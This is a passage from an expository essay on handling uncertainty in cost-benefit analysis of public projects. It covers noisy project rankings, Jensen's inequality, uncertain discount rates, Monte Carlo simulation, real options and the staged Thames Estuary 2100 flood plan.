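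Claxton thinks uncertainty matters to a separate decision, whether to pay for more evidence. In his view, the health service should compare the cost of a trial with the value of the information it would produce, and enlarge the trial until the cost of adding one more patient equals the value of the information that patient adds. With the figures above, no trial that costs more than £0.8 million is worth running. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* lists pilot studies of these methods, applications that British public funders paid for, and work on using them to set research priorities in the United States.

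Tveter, Welde and Odeck (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainties in cost-benefit analyses of road projects*, argue that decision makers who see ranges may choose differently from those who see only point estimates. By Claxton's reasoning, a risk-neutral decision maker should not turn down the project with the higher expected net benefit just because its range is wide, though she may well want to order another study of it.

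The main reply to Claxton is that adoption can be costly to reverse. Hospitals can't recover what they spend on training and equipment if a later trial goes against the treatment. Adoption can also prevent that trial, because few patients will accept a chance of getting the old treatment when their doctor can prescribe the new one.

Suppose a treatment has the same figures as the tunnel, and adopting it now would rule out any further trial. Adopting it now has an expected value of £10 million. If the health service runs a perfect trial and adopts the treatment only if it proves better, it can expect £21.5 million, minus the cost of the trial and the benefits that patients lose in the meantime. It should wait unless these deductions total more than £11.5 million. For a treatment with the road's figures, waiting brings at most £10.8 million before the deductions, so immediate adoption is almost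 certainly better.

The reply refutes the rule of always adopting whichever treatment looks better today, but not Claxton's main point that statistical significance should play no part in the choice. A health service can treat "hold off and run a trial" as a third option and choose whichever of the three has the highest expected net benefit.

### Ranking a national plan with noisy estimates

Flyvbjerg considers cost-benefit analyses of large projects strongly misleading because the forecasts behind them have such large errors. For a single project with an estimate close to zero, like the tunnel, the sign of the estimate is indeed a poor guide. But noise has a different effect when a government with hundreds of candidates and a limited budget has to decide which ones to fund first.

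Asplund and Eliasson (2016), in *Does uncertainty make cost-benefit analyses pointless?*, simulated project selection with data from the national infrastructure plans of Sweden and Norway. They added uncertainty to investment costs, future demand, the effects of each project and the money values assigned to benefits, then measured how the selection of projects and the total benefits changed. Both were "surprisingly insensitive" to every type of uncertainty, even at high levels. Uncertainty about investment costs and demand mattered most.

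In the working-paper version, which appeared under Asplund's earlier name as Thureson and Eliasson (2016), they also found that a 10% cut in general uncertainty raised the benefits of a national plan by nearly 100 million euros. The published abstract gives only a rough range of tens or hundreds of millions for moderate reductions.

A simplified model shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a government funds the top 30% of a long list of equally expensive projects, and that true values and errors follow independent bell curves. Let $k$ be the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values. The noisy ranking's gain over a random choice is then $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ times that of a perfect ranking.

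| Size of errors relative to true differences ($k$) | Share of the best possible gain | Share of funded projects that belong in the true top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 79% |
| 1 | 71% | 64% |
| 2 | 45% | 50% |

When the errors are half as large as the true differences, a fifth of the funded projects are wrong choices, but the government loses only 11% of the possible gain. Most of these projects are close to the cut-off, so they are nearly as good as the ones they displace. Cutting the errors by 10% raises the share of the possible gain that the government captures from 89.4% to 91.2%. If a perfect ranking of a national plan would bring €5 billion more than a random one, that increase is worth €87 million.

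The second and third columns matter to different people. Salo, Liesiö and de Reyck, in *Optimizer's Curse in Project Portfolio Selection*, simulated a funder that uses expert ratings to pick 20 of 100 research proposals. Buying more ratings brought the total value of the funded proposals closer to the best possible, but the paper warns that it is hard to guarantee justice to individual applicants. The paper also tests a cheaper procedure, in which the funder gets one rating for each proposal, drops the lowest-rated half, and buys further ratings only for the rest. With one extra rating for each remaining proposal, this takes 150 ratings instead of the 200 needed to rate every proposal twice, and it avoids spending more money on proposals with little chance of reaching the top 20.

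Börjesson, Eliasson and Lundberg (2014), in *Is CBA Ranking of Transport Investments Robust?*, asked how much a ranking depends on debatable assumptions, such as the value of a life saved or the future price of oil. The candidate projects were 479 road and rail investments shortlisted for the Swedish national plan, according to their 2012 working paper. The table shows how many of the top 150 projects changed with each assumption, as reported in Eliasson's slides, *The use of quantitative policy analysis*.

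| Change in assumptions | Changes in the top 150 |
|---|---|
| Double the safety benefits | 22 |
| Double the freight benefits | 14 |
| Double the benefits to travellers | 11 |
| Double the emission benefits | 5 |
| Different values of time by mode and purpose | 5 |
| A package of climate policies | 3 |
| Double the oil price | 2 |
| A break in the trend of car ownership | 2 |
| No plug-in hybrid cars | 1 |

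Even doubling the value of safety, a drastic change, left 128 of the 150 projects in place. This is good evidence against the complaint that analysts can produce any ranking they like by adjusting the value of time or the oil price. It is weaker evidence about the effect of forecast errors, because each test applies the same change to every project, whereas a traffic forecast may be 40% too high for one road and 30% too low for the next.

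### What the simulations assume

A simulation of this kind compares noisy project values with true ones, but it has to use official estimates as the true values, as the 2013 Swedish simulation of cost overruns did. Those estimates contain errors, so they exaggerate the differences between projects. Eliasson stresses in his slides that the good projects on the Swedish list are much better than the bad ones, even though professionals had shortlisted them all, but some of that difference is probably noise.

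The effect can be large. Suppose the official values have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The true values then have a standard deviation of only 0.6. A researcher who treats the official values as true and adds errors of the same size will find that the ranking achieves 78% of the best possible gain. It actually achieves 60%, and the best possible gain is 40% smaller than the researcher estimates. Cost-benefit analysis would still be well worth using, but it would no longer be fair to call it "surprisingly insensitive" to errors.

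The result also depends on how far projects share their errors, because a shared error can leave the ranking of projects unchanged but still lead a government to accept projects it should reject. Suppose four projects cost £100 million each and have forecast benefits of £180, £150, £120 and £105 million. If the value of travel time is set too high and inflates all these benefits by a quarter, the true figures are £144, £120, £96 and £84 million. A government with £200 million to spend still funds the best two. But a government that builds everything with a positive forecast net benefit builds all four, and loses a total of £20 million on the last two.

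Errors shared by projects of one type can also change the ranking. If planners forecast twice the actual rail traffic, as they did in the older records, a railway with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 2.4 and a true ratio of 1.2 will rank above a road whose ratio is correctly forecast at 1.8. A simulation that draws each project's error independently, with an average of zero, would not include these shared errors.

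How robust the analysis is therefore depends on the decision it has to support, as Welde and Odeck (2021) also conclude in *The Robustness of Cost–Benefit Analyses*. They warn that uncertain parameters can jeopardise its usefulness. David Pannell thinks critics too often forget to ask what would replace it. In Pannell Discussions' *BCA criticisms 2*, he argues that a decision maker who drops the analysis because the numbers are uncertain only hides the uncertainty. He welcomes delay if she uses the time to gather information. To check whether the uncertainty matters, he suggests working out how far an input would have to change to bring the net benefit to zero. For a road with a forecast ratio of 1.2, a 20% rise in cost would be enough, and that is well within Fossen's standard deviation of 33%.

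Asplund and Eliasson's estimate of what better forecasts are worth also depends, as they state, on governments choosing projects by their cost-benefit results. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) found that a project's rate of return did not predict whether it entered Sweden's final investment programme. Eliasson, however, thinks the results probably often influence decisions considerably, though he admits this is hard to know. He adds that attention to cost efficiency seems to filter out the worst investments. If Andersson and colleagues are right, more accurate forecasts would bring Sweden little of the estimated 100 million euros until its governments gave the results more weight.

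## Putting average forecasts into calculations that are not linear

The chance of a wrong decision and the value of a further study both depend on a calibrated estimate of net benefit. But analysts usually calculate net benefit from forecasts of traffic, construction costs and interest rates. Calibrated inputs are guaranteed to give a calibrated result only if the calculation is linear, meaning that each extra vehicle or pound changes the result by the same amount.

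The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved the general result in 1906. Let $X$ be an uncertain quantity, such as traffic, and let $g$ be the calculation that turns it into net benefit. If the graph of $g$ bends downwards, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, then

$$E[g(X)] < g(E[X])$$

The left-hand side is the average net benefit over all the traffic levels that could occur. The right-hand side is the net benefit at the average traffic level, which is what an analyst gets from a single average forecast. If the graph bends upwards, the inequality reverses, and if the graph is a straight line, the two sides are equal. For a smooth curve and moderate errors, the gap between them is roughly

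$$E[g(X)] - g(E[X]) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(\mu)\,\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $X$, and $g''$ measures how sharply the graph bends. Doubling the spread of the forecast errors therefore quadruples the mistake, even if the forecasts have no bias at all.

### Limits on capacity

Suppose a facility has room for 100 users, costs 85 and brings a benefit of 1 per user. Demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, so the average forecast is 100 users, which gives a net benefit of +15. But if 50 people come, the facility loses 35, and if 150 come, it can serve only 100 of them and gains 15. The expected net benefit is therefore −10. With unlimited room, the facility would gain 65 if 150 people came, and the expected net benefit would be +15, as forecast.

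Less extreme errors do less harm. If demand follows a bell curve around 100 with standard deviation $\sigma$, the facility serves $100 - 0.4\sigma$ users on average. With a standard deviation of 25, about the size of recorded errors in road traffic forecasts, the expected net benefit is +5. It falls to zero when the standard deviation is about 38.

De Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006), in *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, valued designs for a multi-storey car park modelled on one at the Bluewater shopping centre in England. They forecast demand for 750 spaces on opening day, growing by another 750 over a decade. On that forecast, the best design had six levels and a net present value of $6.24 million. They then simulated 2,000 scenarios in which demand could be up to 50% above or below the forecast and its growth varied from year to year. The six-level design was worth only $2.87 million on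 average, and a five-level design was slightly better, at $2.94 million.

The average forecast more than doubled the apparent value of the car park, but building the wrong number of levels would have cost only $70,000. The harm would have been greater if the project had been closer to breaking even. With an extra $4 million of costs, the six-level design would have had a forecast gain of $2.2 million but an expected loss of $1.1 million.

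De Neufville and Cardin (2007) analysed another property development, one without a capacity limit, in slides for MIT's Center for Real Estate. The simulated results ranged from a loss of about $58 million to a gain of about $86 million. The average result was $3.17 million, almost the same as the $3.16 million calculated from the single forecast. Very large errors did not distort the average because the calculation was close to linear.

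Flood damage is small until the water passes the top of the dyke, and then it becomes enormous. *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) describes how officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, planned for the Red River to crest at 49 feet in 1997, which was an average figure. The river rose above 50 feet, breached the dykes and forced 50,000 people from their homes. Damage at the average crest would have been slight, so it understated the average damage over all possible crests.

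Construction schedules have the same problem, because a project with tasks that run side by side is finished only when the last one is. Suppose a bridge and its approach road each independently take either 10 or 14 months, with even odds. Each takes 12 months on average, but the road opens after 14 months three times in four, and after 13 months on average. The optimizer's curse arises in the same way, because the higher of two unbiased estimates is too high on average.

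### Congestion relief

Some projects are worth more than the average forecast implies, although Savage writes in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (2026) that Jensen's inequality means everything is late, over budget and below projection. That claim holds for capacity limits and schedules.

Suppose widening a road saves each driver time in proportion to the traffic. The saving is worth £1 per driver with 100 drivers, 50p with 50 drivers and £1.50 with 150. The widening costs £110. At the average forecast of 100 drivers, the net benefit is −£10, so the county would reject the project. But the total saving is £25 with 50 drivers and £225 with 150. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the average saving is £125 and the expected net benefit is +£15.

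In this example the benefit rises with the square of traffic, because more drivers each save more time. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. If traffic errors have a standard deviation of 25%, the expected benefit is therefore about 6% higher than the benefit at average traffic. The gap is larger if delay rises more steeply with traffic. Ukkusuri and Waller, in *An Expression of Long Term Demand Uncertainty*, derived a formula for the expected total delay on a road under the common assumption that each driver's delay rises with the fourth power of traffic. With the same 25% errors, the expected total delay by their formula is 68% greater than the delay at average traffic.

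Proost and van der Loo (2008), in *Transport Infrastructure Investment and Demand Uncertainty*, studied how much capacity a planner should build when demand is uncertain. Their simplest case assumes that delay does not change the number of trips, that delay is proportional to traffic divided by capacity, and that each unit of capacity costs the same. The best capacity is then proportional to the square root of average squared traffic. If demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the planner should build about 12% more than the average forecast suggests. With errors of 25%, the planner should build about 3% more. Fu, van den Berg and Verhoef (2015) also found that uncertain demand justifies a larger road when the government can adjust tolls after it learns what demand is.

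Proost and van der Loo show that a planner should build more road capacity than the average forecast suggests if a 1% rise in the cost of a trip, including time, cuts the number of trips by less than 1%. If it cuts trips by more than 1%, the planner should build less, because new traffic fills much of the extra space and reduces the time saved, and people who easily give up a trip lose little from a shortage.

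Alternatives also weaken the case for building extra capacity. A high-speed railway may compete with airlines, which can add flights within months. If demand turns out to be high, the airlines carry part of it, so extra rail capacity relieves less congestion than it would if the railway were the only option.

The direction of the error depends on whether a project suffers from congestion or relieves it. Calculating benefits at average traffic overstates the average value of a new bridge that jams when traffic is high, and understates the average value of a second bridge built beside it to relieve it. On a road that never fills up, the error is small. Byett, Grimes and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating and assessing travel demand uncertainty in transport investment appraisals*, describe the cost of a trip as flat until traffic nears capacity and rising steeply after that.

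Waller, Schofer and Ziliaskopoulos (2001) found a significant chance that using average demand would rank road improvements wrongly. As a simple remedy, they tested inflating the demand forecast before choosing among improvements. They advise doing this only after the government has set the budget, so that the higher forecast changes which improvements it picks and isn't used to justify more spending.

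### Ratios and products

Ratios are nonlinear in the quantity underneath. Suppose actual construction costs equal the forecast on average, and the logarithm of the ratio between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. That is a spread of about 42%, between the recorded figures for rail and for bridges and tunnels. The average of actual cost divided by forecast is exactly 1, but the average of forecast divided by actual is

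$$E\!\left[\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}}\right] = e^{0.4^2} \approx 1.17$$

An auditor who divided in this direction would conclude that the forecasters had overestimated costs by 17%, when they were right on average.

The same thing happens to benefit-cost ratios. Suppose project A has benefits of £110 million and a certain cost of £100 million, so its ratio is 1.10. Project B has benefits of £100 million and an uncertain cost with an average of £100 million and the spread above. Its average ratio is 1.17, so ranking by average ratio puts B first, although its expected net benefit is zero and A's is £10 million. Dividing average benefits by average costs gives the correct ratio for B, which is 1.00.

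When health economists divide costs by health gains, they must also choose between the ratio of the averages and the average of the ratios. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, showed that only the ratio of the averages follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis. A forum post, *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, lists published estimates for which the two methods give 54 and 31 in one case, 19 and 12 in another, and results that differ by a factor of about ten in a third.

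Products cause trouble when the quantities move together. For two uncertain quantities,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation. For example, traffic and the value people place on their time both tend to rise with incomes. If each has a standard deviation of 25% and their correlation is 0.7, the average benefit is 4.4% higher than the product of the two averages. If the correlation is −0.7, it is 4.4% lower.

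The mistake is larger for a rate that compounds, because the same uncertain rate applies every year. If traffic is equally likely to grow at 0% or 4% a year, an analyst who uses the 2% average will forecast that traffic reaches 1.8 times its present level after thirty years. The average of the two possible outcomes is 2.1 times.

### Discounting at an uncertain rate

Discounting also compounds, so using an average rate leads to very large errors over centuries. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that analysts who don't know the future rate should average the discount factors for each possible rate instead of averaging the rates.

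Suppose the right discount rate is either 2% or 5% for ever, with even odds. The average is 3.5%, the rate that HM Treasury sets for the first thirty years. The table shows the value today of £1,000 at different dates and, in brackets, the single rate that would give the same value. The last column uses a rival method from the economist Christian Gollier.

| Years ahead | Discounted at 3.5% | Averaging the discount factors (Weitzman) | Averaging the growth factors (Gollier) |
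|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £356 | £392 (3.2%) | £326 (3.8%) |
| 100 | £32 | £73 (2.7%) | £14 (4.3%) |
| 200 | £1.03 | £9.56 (2.4%) | £0.12 (4.6%) |

Weitzman's proof shows that the equivalent rate at time $t$ is a weighted average of the possible rates:

$$R(t) = \sum_j w_j(t)\, r_j, \qquad w_j(t) = \frac{p_j e^{-r_j t}}{\sum_i p_i e^{-r_i t}}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of rate $r_j$. As $t$ grows, the weight of every rate except the lowest shrinks towards zero, because at a high rate a distant payment is worth almost nothing today. In the example, the 2% scenario has 95% of the weight after a century. Weitzman assumes that the investment is small and that its payoff does not depend on which scenario occurs.

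Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value*, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He compares a project that earns a guaranteed 1% a year with a capital market that will earn either 0% or 5% a year, with even odds. After 200 years, a dollar in the project has grown to about 7 dollars, and a dollar in the market is worth either 1 dollar or about 17,000. The market's average payoff is nearly 1,200 times the project's. (Gollier's figure is 2,363, which seems to leave out the even odds.) A planner who cares only about the average payoff in 200 years should reject the project, and the discount rate this reasoning implies rises with time towards the highest possible rate.

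Gollier wrote of his own rule and Weitzman's, "I believe that we are both wrong", because neither was based on people's actual preferences. Under Weitzman's rule the present generation bears the risk, since it would invest whatever was needed to guarantee a fixed payment later, while under Gollier's the future generation receives whatever the investment yields.

Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved their disagreement in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* They adjust the probability of each scenario for how much people in it would value an extra unit of consumption. The two methods then give the same discount rate, which declines over time towards its lowest possible value. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume, Weitzman's original formula is exactly right. Freeman (2010), in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant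 Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, also proved that Gollier's rule can reject projects that would make people better off.

Their result depends on shocks to the rate of return being permanent. If rates always drifted back to a known long-run average, high and low years would largely offset each other and there would be less reason for the discount rate to decline. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of US interest rates to measure the effect, but the data were not enough to tell permanent shocks from temporary ones.

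Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, asked whether the United States should follow Britain and France in adopting declining rates. Szekeres (2015), in *When Should the Distant Future Not Be Discounted at Increasing Discount Rates?*, thinks such policies are misguided and disputes that the 2009 paper solved the puzzle. For a road that lasts thirty years, the disagreement changes the value of the last year's benefits by about a tenth either way, but for nuclear waste it can decide the result.

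### Monte Carlo simulation

An analyst can correct all of these errors with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the calculation many times with different possible inputs and averages the results.

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input. It should centre on a calibrated estimate, because the simulation doesn't remove the optimizer's curse.
2. Set the correlations between inputs that tend to move together.
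3. Draw one value for every input.
4. Run the whole model with those values, including capacity limits, congestion and discounting, and record the net benefit.
5. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times and average the recorded net benefits.

For the facility with 100 places, about half the draws give −35 and half give +15, so the average is near −10. For a benefit-cost ratio, the analyst averages benefits and costs separately, then divides.

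The average has sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. For the six-level car park, the simulated net present values ran from a loss of about $25 million to a gain of about $14 million, so an average over 2,000 draws could easily be out by $0.2 million, more than the $0.07 million difference between the five-level and six-level designs. Analysts should therefore test every design on the same draws, so that differences in the results come from the designs rather than from chance differences between draws.

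The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* applies the method to a nuclear power station with about 120 years of cash flows. The net present value is positive only if the discount rate is between 2.25% and 5.25%. Below that range the discounted cost of dismantling the plant is too large, and above it the discounted revenue is too small. At the central rate of 3.5% the station looks worth building. But when the OECD let the rate vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and varied the dismantling costs too, the average net present value was negative.

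The OECD's procedure has an extra step that can mislead. It averages 1,000 draws, repeats this 1,000 times and plots the 1,000 averages. These averages vary about one-thirtieth as much as single draws, so the plot mainly shows how precisely the simulation has estimated the mean. To estimate the chance that the station loses money, an analyst should calculate the share of single draws with a negative result.

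### Missing correlations and invented distributions

Simulations often treat inputs as independent because spreadsheets do so by default. Suppose a road is forecast to cost £100 million, split equally among several items such as earthworks, bridges and surfacing, and the standard deviation of each item's cost is 30% of its forecast. The table shows the standard deviation of the total cost.

| Number of items | Items independent (£ million) | Correlation of 0.5 between items (£ million) |
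|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 23.2 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 21.7 |

If a simulation treats cost items as independent, an analyst can make the forecast look four times as precise just by splitting it into more rows. But wages, fuel prices and bad weather affect many items at once. If the true correlation is 0.5, the chance that a road with twenty items costs more than £120 million is 18%, compared with about 0.14% in the simulation with independent items. Leaving out correlations nearly always makes the range for a cost estimate too narrow, though it can make the range for net benefits too wide, as when a boom raises both a road's benefits and its cost.

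Correlations and many of the distributions are hard to measure. The OECD took the spread of discount rates from a survey of experts, but it calls its standard deviation for dismantling costs "just illustrative". It had no clear source for the correlation between the two, so it tried both −0.7 and +0.7. It reports a long tail of very large losses for the positive correlation. The charts for the two correlations may be swapped, because the worst losses need a high dismantling cost and a low discount rate together, and a negative correlation makes that more likely. If the discount rates followed a bell curve, about 8% of the draws would be negative, and at those rates a bill due in a century would count for more than the same bill today.

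The shape and spread that an analyst invents can decide the answer. For the facility with 100 places, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 gives an expected net benefit of +5, and one with a standard deviation of 40 gives −1. More simulation draws make either figure more precise but provide no evidence about which standard deviation is right. Records of past projects are a better source than guesswork. They matter even more for any rule that relies on the simulated chance of a positive result, since that chance depends on the whole distribution.

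Byett and colleagues doubt that this is enough for major transport projects, because planners seldom know the probabilities of the things that matter most, such as new technology or where firms will build. They recommend decision trees and scenarios, with calculations informing the choice but not necessarily settling it. Not knowing the probabilities is a good reason to distrust a simulated range, but not to go back to the average forecast. Someone who knows only that demand could be well above or below 100 can still see that a facility with 100 places will serve fewer than 100 people on average.

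Simulations can also leave out most of the uncertainty. *Evaluating the Impacts of Parameter Uncertainty in Transportation Demand Models* describes a test that ran a complete traffic model with several hundred combinations of the parameters that govern where and how people travel. The forecasts for busy roads varied by only about 1%, far less than recorded forecast errors, perhaps because the way the model assigns traffic to roads left little room for change. The test also held fixed other inputs that forecasters have often gotten wrong, such as population and the state of the economy.

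## Decisions that cannot be undone and the value of waiting

A Monte Carlo simulation can give a county the right expected net benefit of building a bridge now. Even if that figure is positive, building now may be a mistake if the county could wait a year and learn more, because it can't recover the full cost of a finished bridge. The option value of waiting comes from the chance to learn before making an irreversible commitment.

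### Waiting a year for an answer

Suppose a bridge costs £100 million. It will be worth £160 million if a carmaker opens a factory across the river and £60 million if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will announce its decision within a year. The expected benefit is £110 million, so building now has an expected net benefit of £10 million and passes the usual cost-benefit test.

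If the county waits for the announcement, it will build only if the factory is coming. It then gains £60 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of £30 million. Discounted by one year at 10%, that is worth £27.3 million today, which is £17.3 million more than building now. (This assumes that the bridge costs the same, and is worth the same when it opens, a year later.)

The £17.3 million is the value of information minus the cost of delay. Knowing the answer saves the county a £40 million loss half the time, so the information is worth £20 million. Receiving the £30 million a year late costs £2.7 million.

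The table changes the spread of outcomes but keeps the average at £110 million.

| Value with factory / without (£ million) | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 120 / 100 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 130 / 90 | 10 | 13.6 |
| 160 / 60 | 10 | 27.3 |
| 200 / 20 | 10 | 45.5 |

In the first row, the bridge covers its cost even without the factory, so the announcement can't change the decision and waiting only delays the gain. In the other rows, a wider spread makes waiting more valuable because the county still gets the larger gain if the factory comes, and avoids the larger loss by not building if it doesn't.

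Waiting can also give value to a project that the usual test rejects. A bridge worth either £130 million or £50 million would lose £10 million on average if the county built it now, but the option to build it next year is worth £13.6 million. The county should not build the bridge today, but it should keep the land so that it can build later.

A project is still worth building at once if its average value is far enough above its cost. If the factory moves the bridge's value £50 million above or below its average, the county should build now when that average exceeds about £142 million, or 1.4 times the cost.

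### Wilderness, canals and the missing option

Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s for land that development would permanently change. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, took up the same problem. Development can't be undone, so a decision maker can act on what she later learns about the wilderness's value only if she has preserved it. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future values with their averages ignores this advantage and will recommend development too often, even if the decision maker is risk-neutral.

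Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value", which later writers define as the value of waiting when information will arrive, minus the value of waiting when it won't. For the bridge, that is £27.3 million minus £9.1 million, or £18.2 million. The gain from waiting instead of building now is £17.3 million, which is £0.9 million less because a year's delay reduces the value of the original £10 million by that amount. Economists also use "option value" to mean the extra amount that risk-averse people would pay to keep a park available in case they want to visit it.

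McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, use the example of a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. They point out that building today and building later are mutually exclusive options. Net benefit is still the right measure for choosing between them, and the analyst's mistake is to leave out the option of building later.

### How far benefits must exceed costs

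News about a project usually arrives gradually, and the county may have no deadline for deciding. McDonald and Siegel solved this harder problem, and the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the solution widely known in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

$V$ now stands for the present value of the project's benefits if the county built it today, and $I$ for the cost. News moves $V$ up or down at random, and the volatility, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. The discount rate is $r$. The payout rate, $\delta$, is the share of the project's value that the public loses with each year of delay. It equals the discount rate minus the growth rate the county expects in $V$.

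Suppose the county builds as soon as the benefits reach some target $V^*$. It will then gain $V^* - I$, and the value of that plan today is

$$(V^* - I)\left(\frac{V}{V^*}\right)^{\beta}$$

The second factor is the average discount for the time that $V$ takes to climb to the target. The exponent $\beta$ is the positive solution of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + (r-\delta)\beta - r = 0$$

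A higher target brings a larger gain but a longer wait. Setting the slope of the plan's value with respect to $V^*$ to zero gives the best target:

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\, I$$

With a volatility of 0.2 and both rates at 4%, the middle term of the equation for $\beta$ is zero, which leaves $0.02\,\beta(\beta-1) = 0.04$. So $\beta$ is 2 and $V^*$ is $2I$, which means the county should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

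If a bridge costs £100 million and its benefits are now £150 million, building now gains £50 million. Waiting until the benefits reach £200 million is worth £100 million × 0.75², or £56.3 million. Waiting for £250 million is worth £54 million, and waiting for £300 million is worth £50 million. A county that sets its target somewhat too high or too low therefore loses little. Even when the benefits only equal the cost, the right to build later is worth £25 million.

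The threshold rises with volatility. With both rates still at 4%, it is as follows.

| Volatility per year | Benefits needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 30% | 2.76 |
| 40% | 3.73 |

McDonald and Siegel note that 20% is about the volatility of the stock market, and it is probably too high for an ordinary road. The 25% spread of road traffic errors builds up over the years between forecast and opening. If it builds up evenly over ten years, the volatility is about 8% a year and the threshold is 1.3. Part of the error comes from faults in the traffic model, which the county won't discover by waiting. Requiring every road's benefits to be twice its cost would therefore be too strict. But building a road with a forecast ratio of 1.1 may well be premature, even if the forecast is calibrated.

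The link between volatility and the threshold also depends on who bears the risk. McDonald and Siegel warned that their results could reverse if investors dislike risk. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model* (2020) develops the point. Investors demand a higher return from a project whose value rises and falls with the economy, so they lose more by waiting, which lowers the threshold. Suppose the value grows by 2% a year, and the required return is 4% with no volatility and rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points of volatility. The threshold is then 2.0 at zero volatility, 1.4 at 10%, 1.6 at 20% and 2.0 at 40%. A government that discounts every project at the same official rate ignores this effect, so its thresholds rise steadily with volatility.

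### Building in stages

Often a county can't wait, but it can avoid committing to everything at once. Suppose the old bridge must close this year, before the carmaker's announcement. A wide replacement costs £100 million and, as before, is worth £160 million with the factory and £60 million without. A narrow one costs £60 million and is worth £90 million with the factory and £60 million without. For another £5 million, the county can build the narrow bridge on foundations strong enough for extra lanes, which it could add next year for £45 million.

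| Design | Cost now (£ million) | Expected net benefit (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 100 | 10.0 |
| Narrow | 60 | 15.0 |
| Narrow, with stronger foundations | 65 | 21.4 |

If the factory comes, widening raises the bridge's value from £90 million to £160 million. After the cost of the work, the gain is £25 million, which is worth £22.7 million today, and there is a 50% chance of getting it. The stronger foundations cost £5 million, so they are worth buying as long as the chance of a factory is above 22%. If the factory goes elsewhere, an auditor will find that the county never used them, but buying them was still a good decision given the odds.

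Reserving land works the same way. A county that buys a strip beside a new road pays a little now so that it can widen the road later without demolishing houses.

The county can learn some things only by starting work. Suppose a tunnel costs £100 million and is equally likely to be worth £160 million, in firm rock, or £60 million, in wet ground, after allowing for the extra work. Waiting won't reveal the ground, but a pilot bore will, and it makes up the first £10 million of the cost. The county can then stop if the ground is wet, so its expected net benefit is −10 + ½ × (160 − 90), or £25 million, compared with £10 million if it commits to the whole tunnel at the start. If the county learned about the ground only after spending £50 million, it would finish the tunnel either way, because the remaining £50 million would buy a tunnel worth at least £60 million, and the expected net benefit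 would again be £10 million. In this example, building in stages helps only if the county learns about the ground before it has spent £40 million.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences show how a government can use this reasoning over a century. They include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a line of steel gates that close against storm tides. They protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. Nobody knows how fast sea levels will rise over the century. Building now for the worst case could waste billions of pounds, but defences built for the average case could fail.

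The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began carrying out a staged plan in 2012. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current sequence. Defences downstream of the barrier must rise by 30 to 60 centimetres by 2040, and some of those upstream by about 50 centimetres by 2050. A new or upgraded barrier must be working by 2070, and further stages follow until 2120. The dates will change with the sea level, but the required heights will not.

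Each date is a trigger point, the latest date by which the agency can decide. To find it, the agency estimates when a defence will stop giving enough protection, then subtracts the time that design and construction take. The barrier has to be ready by 2070, so the agency must decide by 2040.

Four of the agency's seven options for the barrier have very similar balances of costs and benefits. These include upgrading the present barrier and building a new one at either of two sites downstream. Current projections of sea level do not justify three costlier designs, which have a second set of gates and locks for ships, though the agency expects London to need one of them by 2120. Choosing now would gain little, and the agency could not use what it learns before 2040 to make the choice.

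Keeping all seven options open has a cost. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. Its areas of interest for a new barrier cover 4 square kilometres at one site and 7 at the other.

An adaptive plan also needs someone to check whether its assumptions still hold. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff review indicators such as the condition of the defences and the rate of sea level rise every five years, and update the plan every ten. The ten-year review, published in 2021, found that sea level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that defences were deteriorating faster because of climate change. But Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising at the rate the original plan had anticipated, so there was no reason in the review to move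 the 2070 date for the barrier.

The number of barrier closures was more worrying. Engineers need time between closures for maintenance, so the agency wants to average no more than 50 a year. Higher walls upstream let it leave the gates open on more high tides. The agency used a Monte Carlo model of future closures to reconsider when those walls had to be raised.

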